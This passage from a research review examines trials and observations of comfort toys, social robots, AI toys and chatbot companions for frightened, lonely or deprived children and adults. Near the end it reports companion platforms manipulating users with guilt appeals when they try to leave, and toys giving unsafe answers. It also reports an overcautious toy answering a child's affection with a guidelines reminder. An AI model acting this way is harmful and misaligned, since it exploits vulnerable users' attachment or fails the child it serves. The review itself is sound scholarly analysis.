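The experiments measured where children looked, which sounds or words they learned, and how distressed they were over minutes, days or weeks. None tested whether a child would run to a machine when hurt or trust a foster parent a year later. The toddlers with QRIO had by far the longest contact, at most about 37 hours over five months. A bear that shared the girl's cot and playtime could be with her that long in a week.

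## Trials of comfort toys, robots and chatbots

The controlled trials closest to giving a deprived child an AI companion gave dolls, robots or chatbots to frightened, ill or lonely people, and mostly measured how they felt soon afterwards. These trials are relevant to the third premise of the "better than nothing" argument, that children would benefit from a companion in practice, but mainly to whether it would comfort them in the moment.

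### A toy puppy for children exposed to war

During the 2006 war between Israel and Hizballah, many families from northern Israel took shelter in a tent camp on a beach further south. Sadeh, Hen-Gal and Tikotzky (2008), in *Young children's reactions to war-related stress*, tested a doll there with children aged two to seven. An adult showed the child a long-legged toy spaniel called Huggy and said he was sad because he was far from home and had nobody to look after him. The adult then asked the child to be Huggy's friend, hug him a lot and take him to bed. This took about ten minutes, and the team asked parents to keep reminding the child to look after Huggy.

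The team interviewed the parents of 74 children and advised them all on handling a child's fears, but gave only 35 of the children a doll. Three weeks after the war, they reached 62 of the families by telephone. Reactions such as nightmares, crying and fear of going to sleep had fallen substantially among children with a doll and hardly changed among the others, a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. However, the researchers had tended to give dolls to the most distressed children, whose scores were most likely to fall anyway.

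Sadeh and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because children who were more attached to the doll had fewer stress reactions at follow-up (a correlation of −0.46). But that correlation comes from only about 26 children, and a child who is already calming down may play with a doll more.

In their second, better study, they randomly chose 11 of 16 preschool classes in the affected areas to receive dolls. Two psychologists visited each of these classes for half an hour and gave every child a puppy doll with its name on the collar. Two months later, an interviewer who did not know which children had dolls telephoned the parents. Of the 191 children in the classes with dolls, 71% had no severe stress symptoms, compared with 39% of the 101 children in the other classes.

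Children in the same class share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, so 292 children in 16 classes provide less information than 292 children assigned individually. If differences between classes accounted for 5% of the variation in stress, an average class size of 18 would reduce the effective sample by a factor of 1 + 17 × 0.05 = 1.85, to about 158 children. A gap of 32 percentage points would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

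Bias is a more serious problem, because the only measure was the answers of parents who knew whether their child had a doll. The other classes received no visit, so the children with dolls may have benefited from the attention of the psychologists, and of the parents and teachers who reminded them about the puppy.

If the Huggy doll did help, it may be because looking after him made children feel competent, took their minds off their own fears, or gave them something to hold. Some parents said their children looked for him and hugged him when they heard explosions. A later trial, *The HuggyPuppy Intervention for War-related Distress* (2023), was designed to compare five kinds of doll among children aged three to eight during the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. Every child was to receive a doll, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better than having none. Ulm University Hospital's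 *Huggy Puppy* describes a project for Ukrainian refugee children in Germany in 2022 and 2023. No results from either appear to be available.

Huggy cannot talk or respond, so anyone selling a talking bear for frightened children should have to show that the chatbot adds something to the plush toy. The children in these studies also had parents, who could comfort them and remind them about Huggy. A child in an institution might enjoy looking after Huggy just as much, but she would still need a caregiver.

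### A toy with a heartbeat and a real dog

Purrble is a furry toy that the user calms by stroking it until its fast simulated heartbeat slows. According to *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support*, it has no AI, screen or internet connection. *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* reports a 13-week trial with 153 participants who had thoughts of self-harm. All made a safety plan, and a random half also received a Purrble. At the end, those with the toy reported less difficulty managing their emotions, by 3.04 points (95% range 1.16 to 4.92). They rated themselves and knew they had received the toy, so their expectations may account for some of the difference.

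Few experiments with comfort objects have selected children by attachment. *Animal-Assisted Interventions With Dogs in Special Education*, a systematic review, describes two that put boys with insecure or disorganised attachment through a stressful test, accompanied by a real dog, a friendly adult or a toy dog. The boys' cortisol rose less and fell faster with the real dog than with the adult or the toy, and boys who stroked the dog more had lower cortisol. *Effects of Social Support by a Dog on Stress Modulation*, one of the two, selected 47 boys aged 7 to 11 from a group of 88.

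Both the toy and the friendly adult did worse than the living dog with the children whose attachments most resemble those of deprived children. The adult's result suggests that some of these boys may find it hard to take comfort from an unfamiliar person, which is a reason to think a non-human companion might help them. But the dog was warm and alive, unlike an AI companion. The toy might also have worked better if the boys had owned it for months before the test.

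### The Huggable robot

Huggable is a robotic teddy bear developed by the MIT Media Lab, Boston Children's Hospital and Northeastern University. *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan et al., 2019) randomly assigned 54 patients aged 3–10 to the robot, an animated bear on a tablet, or a plush bear. Each child had one 30-minute session.

People controlled all three bears. A child life specialist, who helps children cope with being in hospital, spoke for the robot through a smartphone inside it, while engineers moved its head and limbs. Staff also operated the tablet bear remotely. A specialist in the room held the plush bear and played its part, which took fewer staff than the robot. The trial therefore compared three ways for an adult to play with a child.

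Children who met the robot reported more positive feelings than those who met the plush bear. Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* reports that 92% of the children who met the robot wanted to play with it again, compared with 63% for the plush bear. The tablet bear was about as popular as the robot. Wrist sensors detected no reliable difference in arousal or stress between the three groups.

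The hospital excluded 5 of the 18 children assigned to the robot because of technical faults, trouble with the wrist sensor, or fear of the robot, so the 92% is probably 12 of the remaining 13. In the worst case, if none of the excluded children wanted a second session, the share would be 12 of 18, or 67%, which is close to the figure for the plush bear. Any child excluded for fear of the robot should count against it.

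The researchers took their measurements just before and after the session, so the trial cannot show whether the children would have lost interest within a week. The children who responded best were aged five to eight, talkative, and well enough to join in. Some hugged the bear or offered it a pillow. A language model could now supply the conversation without a specialist, but that would be a different treatment from the one tested.

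### Other robot trials with children

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses*, reviewed 13 randomised trials with 619 children and teenagers in hospital. Combining the five trials with usable pain scores, they found less pain among children who had a robot. The results for anxiety, fear and distress were unclear. Anxiety scores averaged 1.00 lower with a robot, but the 95% range ran from 2.44 lower to 0.44 higher.

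Many of the trials took place around painful procedures such as needle insertions, where a robot may help mainly by distracting the child. Distraction is useful for a few minutes in a hospital but less useful to a child who has nobody to put her to bed. In 11 of the 13 trials the child had only one session with the robot, and no session lasted longer than 40 minutes. Equipment failed in four trials, affecting 26 of 43 children in one of them.

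One small trial in the review, of 18 girls in hospital, is more relevant to how a companion might support human care. Pain and anxiety fell when the child and her parent used a robot together. A robot that gives an adult and a child something to do together might also be useful in an institution, if an adult is free to join in.

Most recent research is still about hospitals. *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety* (Kauppinen, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of robots with children having surgery. No known trial from 2025 or 2026 gave an AI companion or social robot to children who were in foster care, living in institutions, or displaced from their homes, though a small one could easily have been missed, particularly among displaced children.

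### Short-term relief from loneliness in adults

The evidence that chatbots comfort adults is better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had American adults spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion or a stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. The table shows average loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
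|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking with the AI companion and talking with a stranger each lowered loneliness by about seven points. The change among people who watched YouTube could be due to chance, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The conversation with a stranger was a fairly weak comparison, because both people were doing a paid online task and had no reason to expect to meet again.

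The same team then ran a second experiment to test whether the relief lasts. 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute conversations with a companion that remembered earlier sessions, while another 362 only reported their loneliness once a day. Averaged over the week, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same on each of the other six.

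If the benefit had built up, people with the companion should have started each new conversation less lonely than the control group, but there is little sign that they did. Their loneliness score averaged 36.6 before the conversations, no better than the control group's 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring or got used to answering them. De Freitas, in the later paper that calls companions "hyper attachment objects", describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

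The relief still has value even though, like a meal, it has to be repeated. But a child who felt better after every conversation might be just as lonely a month later.

The team also compared three chatbots built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 points with a formal assistant, and did not fall with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three gave contingent responses, so responding promptly was not enough to reduce loneliness. People felt much more "heard" by the caring companion, and De Freitas and colleagues think this explains most of the difference. But they did not assign that feeling at random, and people whose mood has improved may give a chatbot more credit for listening.

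### A chatbot compared with a fellow student

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, ran a more demanding comparison with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

Only texting with another student reduced loneliness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. The chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). This fits the week-long experiment reasonably well, because a chatbot can improve someone's mood after each conversation without making them less lonely in general.

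De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A version of Sam with a good memory might have done better. Meeting may have helped the human pairs, but being able to meet is one of the advantages of a human partner. A fellow student can become a friend or introduce someone to other friends. Each pairing also gave company to two lonely students, whereas a chatbot helps only one.

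For a children's home, the obvious equivalent is to help older children make friends with each other. Withdrawn children, like Harlow's isolated monkeys, may not make the first approach. Unlike the students, they may therefore need an adult to arrange and supervise their friendships.

### Dependence over four weeks

Two large trials followed adults for four weeks. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

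By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could have caused either change. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more.

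The voices appeared to reduce dependence compared with text, but only after an adjustment for time spent using the chatbot. People given the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, and longer use increases dependence, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. This trial is therefore weak evidence that a talking toy would be safer than a texting app.

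*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much an AI model showed relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion and interest in the user. A model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers, and the team found a direction in these numbers, *v*, that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding λ*v* to the model's internal state made the model warmer when λ was positive and more distant when λ was negative. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ between −1 and 1, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday.

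People with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended than people with the distant versions, by 6.0 points out of 100. They also had a stronger desire for future AI companionship, by 5.8 points. The relationship-seeking versions became less engaging over the month, and their lead over the distant ones fell from 11 points to 4. They had no detectable benefit for emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health.

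About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a distant one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These estimates are based on changes in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses of addiction. The effects on attachment also peaked at moderate warmth, so making a companion slightly less affectionate may not make it safer.

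Four weeks may be too short to detect harm or benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But it was not a trial, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

### Lonely adults and deprived children

The adults and students in these trials already knew what close relationships were like, and most had other people in their lives. A chatbot may make them feel heard because it resembles friends and relatives who have listened to them before. A child who has rarely been listened to might get less from that resemblance, or she might become more attached to the chatbot because she has so little else. We can't tell from these trials which is more likely.

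Reducing loneliness is also an awkward goal for deprived children. Psychologists define loneliness as the gap between the contact people have and the contact they want, so it can shrink because they get more contact or because they want less. An adult who no longer minds an evening alone may be better off, but a toddler who stops wanting people has lost one of the few things that could bring an adult to her.

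Some of these studies assessed participants' existing attachments at the start, but none tested whether anyone became securely attached to a toy or machine, or more secure with other people. Sadness at losing a chatbot, or a wish to keep a robot, shows only how strong a bond is. Reports of children hugging Huggy when they heard explosions are closer to the safe-haven behaviour that attachment researchers look for, but they are anecdotal.

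A trial in an institution should compare the machine with human help of similar cost. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced people's loneliness through phone calls from trained callers, each lasting about ten minutes, two to five times a week. Giving fifteen children ten minutes each of an adult's undivided attention, five times a week, would take twelve and a half hours, about a third of a full-time job. Many children's homes that can afford a set of talking bears and their subscriptions could at least try this for a few weeks.

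## Observations and surveys of children who use AI companions

In the hospital trials, adults usually controlled what the robot said and did, but AI toys and companion apps generate their own responses to the children who own them. Researchers have watched young children play with AI toys, consumer groups have tested the toys, and surveys have asked teenagers about companion apps. Almost none of this work compares similar children with and without a companion, so it can't establish whether companions help or harm them. It provides better evidence about how the products respond to a sad or frightened child and which children turn to them for comfort.

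### Preschool children and Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, developmental psychologists at the University of Cambridge, led the first systematic study of generative AI toys and children up to age five, and published their report, *AI in the Early Years*, in March 2026. The project found very little earlier research. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* reports that only seven of the 346 results from a search of four databases were studies of such toys for this age group. Those seven dealt with teaching children about AI, toy design and users' experience, and offered little or no evidence about children's development or mental health.

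The team filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio, at London children's centres. Sessions lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to AcademicJobs. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children hugging and kissing the AI toy Gabbo and telling it that they loved it. One suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Small children also kiss toys that can't answer, and Goodacre warned that the behaviour with Gabbo might only reflect a vivid imagination.

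When a three-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) reports that the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad". The reply made some sense given that mistake, but the boy couldn't know the toy had misheard him, and it didn't acknowledge his sadness. A person who misheard him could still have seen his face. The reply was contingent but not sensitive, and a better language model wouldn't have fixed that unless the toy also heard better or could see him.

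When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Gibson thought the safety rules had overcompensated. She suggested that the toy could call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy and doesn't have feelings like the child's, and invite a hug. She wanted to test such a reply with families first.

The toy was also poor at pretend play. When a child offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It ignored interruptions and sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the same sessions, adds that the children wanted to include other people in their play, which the toy handled badly. This would be a serious weakness if the toddlers on the ward shared a toy.

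Goodacre mainly worries that a child will confide in the toy instead of an adult, and so get comfort from neither. The parents in London were close by, so a disappointed child could turn to them, but the girl on the ward would often have no one else to turn to.

A study of 14 children playing with one toy for a few minutes can identify kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are or how they would affect a child who encountered them every day for a year.

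### Disadvantaged children and the people who work with them

The Childhood Trust, a London charity for children in poverty, commissioned the Cambridge project, which focused on children from disadvantaged areas. The University of Cambridge's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage* explains that Goodacre wanted to know whether AI toys widen the gap between these children and better-off ones or could help close it. Answering that would require comparing children with and without the toys over months, in both richer and poorer families, rather than watching one group for a few minutes.

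Disadvantage is also different from psychosocial deprivation, since a poor family can be very responsive. Each child in the study had a parent who took part in an interview about the toy, so the results are probably a better guide to how Gabbo behaves than to how a deprived child would react to it.

The team also surveyed people who work with young children. Nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for this age group, and 69% thought their sector needed more guidance. The survey had 39 respondents, according to AcademicJobs, so 69% is about 27 people.

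*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that participants in focus groups and a workshop thought AI toys might help with language and communication but considered friendship an unsuitable role for them. According to AcademicJobs, they disagreed about lonely children. Some saw potential in the toys, while others insisted that human company is better. These are expectations, since few participants can have watched a child use such a toy for long. The hope about language is better supported, because young children have understood a story roughly as well when a smart speaker asked them questions as when an adult did.

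Participants also feared that any benefits would go only to families who could afford the toys. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* repeats this concern. Suskind fears nearly the opposite, that poorer children will get machines while richer children get people. Both could happen, because an AI toy is a luxury for a family that struggles to pay for food but costs an institution far less than a carer.

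### Eight older children and three toys

For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 at the University of Washington in two sessions in October 2025. The children played in small groups with the Curio toys Gabbo, Grem and Grok, then completed unfinished comic strips about what such a toy might do next. They belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, so they knew the adults in the room and were used to giving opinions.

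At first the children treated the toys much like new classmates, asking their names, birthdays and favourite colours. One girl asked Gabbo for its phone number and was disappointed that it had none, because she wanted one "so it can talk to us whenever they want".

The toys were hard to switch off because they stopped only for the exact phrase "go to sleep". A boy who said "go to bed" got more suggestions for games, and he complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A toy that can't recognise when a child wants to stop gives her less control than a doll does, even if it asks what she would like to do. Children who asked for music were sometimes sent to Curio's phone app, which two boys described as advertising.

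Several children became hostile to the toys, calling them ugly and dumb and talking about throwing them into the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When one boy said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard this as something about killing rocks and kept talking cheerfully. Dangol and colleagues worry that a toy that never objects may teach children that they can treat others however they like.

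This is possible, but the study doesn't show it. Children have always been rough with toys, and Dangol and colleagues acknowledge that testing limits is a normal part of play. Adults who are present can teach the social lesson that the toy doesn't, as the teachers did with QRIO. A child who has seen a lot of violence and mostly plays with a toy alone would miss that correction.

The comic strips these children completed suggest how they would react if a toy let them down. In one, the toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. A boy drew himself throwing it in the bin, while a girl left it alone in the playroom and decided not to tell it any more secrets. In another, the toy calls the child a cry baby, and a girl drew herself getting her sister to help. In a third, the toy has forgotten the child's friends and asks for $4.99 a month to remember them. The girl who completed that strip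 thought the explanation was fair but questioned the price.

UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) quotes Dangol warning parents that such toys could manipulate children into attachment, but in the sessions the children showed more irritation than devotion. Two sessions are too few to tell whether either would last. These children also had friends, siblings and parents, so they could give up on a toy and still have company. A child with nobody else might put up with much more before giving up on it.

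### Tests of AI toys by adults

Adult testers can ask a toy questions that researchers couldn't ethically prompt a child to ask. For Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*, testers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and judged 27% of the outputs from Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 unsuitable for children. These included risky advice and content about drugs and self-harm. The testers raised sensitive subjects on purpose, so the proportion in ordinary play is probably lower.

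When a tester mentioned being hurt, scared or in danger, the toys sometimes suggested telling a trusted adult, sometimes treated the danger as part of a game, and sometimes refused to discuss it. This result is the most relevant to attachment because a safe haven has to be dependable at such moments. Common Sense Media recommends against AI toys for children aged five and under. In its poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, while 56% explicitly did not.

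In the US PIRG Education Fund's tests in November 2026, a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives around the house. Daily Voice also reports that a plastic bunny made by Alilo produced sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a detailed review after the first. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which had failed badly in 2025, now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones. Companies can therefore reduce the problem, but someone buying toys for a children's home can't tell from the box which companies have.

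If a manufacturer only makes a toy's filter stricter, the toy will give fewer answers like the panda's list of knives but more cold replies to affectionate children, like Gabbo's answer to "I love you." To avoid both, the toy has to interpret what the child means, which is hard when it mishears three-year-olds.

Privacy is also a problem in a shared home. PIRG's researchers found that Curio's Grok and a robot pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversation whenever they were on. The Ropet also took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode for minors that the company says prevents this. On the ward, such a toy would record fourteen other toddlers and the staff, rather than just one family as it would in a bedroom at home.

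According to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Curio describes its safeguards as "meticulously designed" and encourages parents to monitor conversations and choose suitable controls. This may work in a family that has the time, but a staff member looking after several toddlers is unlikely to read all their transcripts.

### Surveys of teenagers

Most teenagers in the United States have tried an AI companion, though far fewer depend on one. Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. As De Freitas summarises the results, 72% had used a companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day. About a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and 31% found these conversations at least as satisfying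 as those with friends. Only 12% used one for emotional or mental health support.

The one-third figure includes anyone who had made this choice even once. A teenager might reasonably ask a machine about an embarrassing rash before asking her father. The survey doesn't show whether she later told him too, or would otherwise have told nobody.

No known survey reports companion use separately for children in foster care or institutions. A general survey would include too few of them to analyse easily as a group. If one teenager in 200 were in foster care, a sample of 1,060 would include about five. Common Sense Media considers children who are isolated, anxious or depressed especially likely to become dependent on a companion, because it offers a refuge from the difficulty of making friends. This is reasonable, but it is the organisation's judgement and isn't based on a comparison of such children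 with others.

### Why lonely users don't show that companions cause loneliness

If lonely children are more likely to seek out a companion, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the companion has no effect. Researchers call this selection. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 20. Half of the lonely teenagers use a companion, compared with one in eight of the others, which makes 100 users from each group. Users would then average 40 on the scale and non-users 25.

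Half the users are lonely teenagers, who score 60, and half are others, who score 20, so users average 40. The non-users are 100 lonely teenagers and 700 others, so they average (100 × 60 + 700 × 20)/800, or 25. Users are therefore 15 points lonelier even though the companion has had no effect. If it lowered every user's loneliness by 5 points, users would still be 10 points lonelier than non-users, and a careless reader would conclude that it had harmed them.

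Selection can also make a companion look more beneficial than it is. If the staff of a children's home gave the talking bears to the toddlers who chattered most, those children would probably have better vocabularies a year later with or without a bear. The direction of the bias depends on who gets a companion and why, so researchers need to record both. Measuring children before they start using a companion helps, but it may not account for a child who takes one up because her life has just got worse. Random assignment deals with both problems, so the loneliness trials are more informative than any survey, even though they studied adults.

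People seem to become more attached to objects when other people are unreliable, so selection effects are especially likely among deprived children, who have had less reliable carers than almost anyone. If these children turn out to be very attached to their AI companions, their history may explain it better than any feature of the product.

### What teenagers and their parents report

In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. They found 1,489 relevant posts in two forums for teenagers and 139 in six forums for parents, written between January 2023 and July 2026. A language model sorted the posts by subject, allowing several subjects per post, and the researchers checked a sample of its work.

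| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Risk of sexual or unsuitable content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk of attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Risk of less contact with people | 9% | 9% |
| Benefit of emotional support | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what a parent can notice. Explicit messages stand out when a parent reads a chat log, and a parent may catch a child typing at two in the morning. But a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other. The strategies parents described fit this explanation. They restricted access in 39% of posts and monitored use in 37%, but took part in the conversations in only 3% (four posts).

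The forums could account for part of the pattern. Parents tend to post after an alarming discovery, so problems are probably more common in their posts than in their homes. Many also wrote about children much younger than the teenagers. The model agreed only moderately with human coders when identifying emotional support as a benefit. The gap between 27% and 5% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

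Some of the teenagers' posts come close to describing deprivation. One writer had no family to confide in and said only ChatGPT was left. Another considered an AI a close friend because making friends locally had been hard. Others credited a chatbot with easing their depression. These accounts are a reason not to assume that taking a companion away from an isolated teenager is harmless. But they come from people who kept using the product, and one writer said they no longer interacted with real people.

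An adult who sees a young person's conversation with an AI companion may still misjudge its risk. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and specialists in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Parents tended to see a high risk as soon as a worrying subject such as suicide came up. The specialists looked for patterns over time, such as repeated mentions of self-harm or growing dependence. Both groups thought a young person's history of trauma or mental illness affected the risk.

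If the specialists are right, institutions are badly placed to judge. Only someone who is there for several months can see a pattern over that time, and staff who work in shifts or leave after a year each see only part of it. Whoever is on duty could find the pattern in the toy's own records, but then the child would have no private conversations.

### Updates, limits and shutdowns

A company can change or withdraw a companion without asking the child who uses it. The closure of Moxie's manufacturer is the clearest example involving children, but the evidence is mainly a few distressing videos. The evidence about adults is better. *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (De Freitas and three colleagues, 2026) found that Reddit posts were sadder after Replika removed erotic role-play.

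The team compared the reaction to Replika's update with what users wrote when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both updates made users angry, but the posts about Replika were sadder and contained more language suggesting poor mental health. Users of either product who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write this way and to long for the old version.

Some of this might be ordinary annoyance at losing a feature people liked. But Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app or brand, while being about equally disappointed by either loss. This suggests that users expect losing a companion to be a different kind of experience from a bad update. However, people don't always predict their own grief well, and committed Replika users are an unusual group.

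A temporary loss can also matter. Common Sense Media found that some toys advertise constant availability but limit free use to 30 hours a month. If the girl on the ward used her bear for three hours a day, it would stop responding after ten days and stay silent until the next month. She is too young to understand that a subscription limit caused the silence. Attachment researchers have found that people whose attachment figures respond inconsistently may become anxious and seek more reassurance, and the limit makes the bear inconsistent by design.

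An interruption can also be dangerous for an older child who relies on a companion in a crisis. Berkane and colleagues describe a teenager who asked, during a chatbot outage, how to hold back suicidal thoughts without it. A good human helper arranges for somebody else to answer when they are unavailable.

Children in care have often already lost several adults, and in the Bucharest study, those who had left their first foster family were doing worse by adolescence than those who stayed. Nobody has studied whether losing an AI companion adds to that kind of harm. It might matter little compared with losing a foster mother, but it might also confirm a child's growing expectation that anyone who is kind to her will soon leave.

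### Guilt appeals when a user tries to leave

Some products also make it hard for the user to end a conversation. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative replies when people tried to leave. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user by the wrist. In a sample of the general population, such replies significantly increased engagement.

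AI toys have behaved in a milder way. *Trouble in Toyland* (U.S. PIRG Education Fund, 2025) tested four and found that some acted dismayed. FlowingData (2025) quotes the finding that two of the toys at times discouraged testers from leaving. Miko 3, a small robot with large eyes on a screen, once shook its head and looked sad. The Curio toys that did not respond to "go to bed" affected the children in Washington similarly, though apparently because of a rigid command rather than an attempt to make anyone feel guilty.

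Looking after Huggy, the supposedly sad toy spaniel, may have helped children exposed to war, so an appeal for care is not always bad for a child. Huggy's sadness gave children something to do, and they could put the toy down whenever they liked. But an AI companion that looks sad when a child leaves gives her a reason to stay, and its manufacturer may earn more if she does.

If De Freitas is right that guilt appeals work better on more attached users, a child with few other attachments would be among the easiest to keep engaged, but no one has tested this in children. The girl on the ward will usually put the bear down because someone has come to feed her, bathe her or introduce her to a possible foster parent, so a sad look from the bear at that moment competes for her attention with the person she needs most.

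## Measurements of how devices change human care

Displacement occurs when a device replaces human care or relationships. Adults may do less for a child who has a device, the child may seek people out less, or an institution may hire fewer people. Researchers can measure all three, for example in words per hour, visits to a caregiver or paid hours on a roster, but a study that measures only one can miss the others. For example, a study that counts only the words staff say to a child per hour could miss a loss of care if they talk as much as ever during each shift but the director leaves a vacant post unfilled.

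People who argue that an AI companion is "better than nothing" assume that the child keeps all the human contact she already has. Nobody appears to have tested this assumption for AI companions in institutions, so the evidence comes from families with screens and electronic toys, adults who use chatbots, and nursing homes with robots.

### Recordings of speech in homes

For *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (2024), Brushe, Haag and colleagues recorded 220 Australian families every six months while their children were between 12 and 36 months old. The child wore a small recorder in a shirt pocket for 16 hours. Software counted adult words near the child, the child's vocalisations, and conversational turns, in which an adult and the child answer each other within a few seconds. Researchers listened to the stretches of electronic noise to work out which came from a screen.

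At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer child vocalisations and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. The children averaged 172 minutes of screen time on the day of the recording. If the relationship is linear, they missed about 1,139 adult words and 194 turns. They heard about 16,300 words and took part in 734 turns, so they would have missed 7% of the words and 21% of the turns they would otherwise have had. The software counts any adult speech within about three metres, whoever it is meant for, so perhaps the adults kept talking to each other while talking less with the child.

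These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before Brushe and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the mother's education and distress, children with more screen time at 36 months had no fewer turns and vocalised slightly more. At 12 months there was no clear link even after adjustment. A parent may also put the television on because she is already too tired to talk.

A 2009 study by Dimitri Christakis and others, described by Brushe and colleagues, used a stronger comparison, between days when the same child was exposed to more audible television and days with less. This rules out fixed differences between families as an explanation, but not differences between good and bad days. Each hour of television was associated with 770 fewer adult words, or about 13 fewer a minute, which is twice the later estimate.

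A loss of this size probably does an ordinary child little harm. *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development* (Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues, 2025) uses the same group of families to estimate how conversational turns affect scores on a language test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. It estimates that four-year-olds would average 97.2 if they had always had as few turns as the bottom 5% of the sample, and 102.2 if they had always had the median number. If every turn counts equally at every age, losing 194 turns a day throughout early childhood would lower a child's score by about two points. The method is designed to imitate a randomised trial, but it works only if the researchers measured every important influence on both talk and language.

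### Play with electronic toys, blocks and books

Sosa (2016), in *Association of the type of toy used during play*, assigned toys to parents and infants instead of observing their usual play. Twenty-six parents played at home with their infants, aged 10 to 16 months, in 15-minute sessions with three sets of toys. According to PsyPost's *Study links electronic toys to decreased language learning among infants* (2015), the electronic set was a baby laptop, a talking farm and a toy mobile phone. The traditional set was a wooden puzzle, a shape-sorter and rubber blocks, and the third set was five board books.

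| What they played with | Parent's words per minute | Parent's words about the content, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic toys | 39.6 | 1.9 |
| Traditional toys | 55.6 | 4.1 |
| Books | 66.9 | 7.0 |

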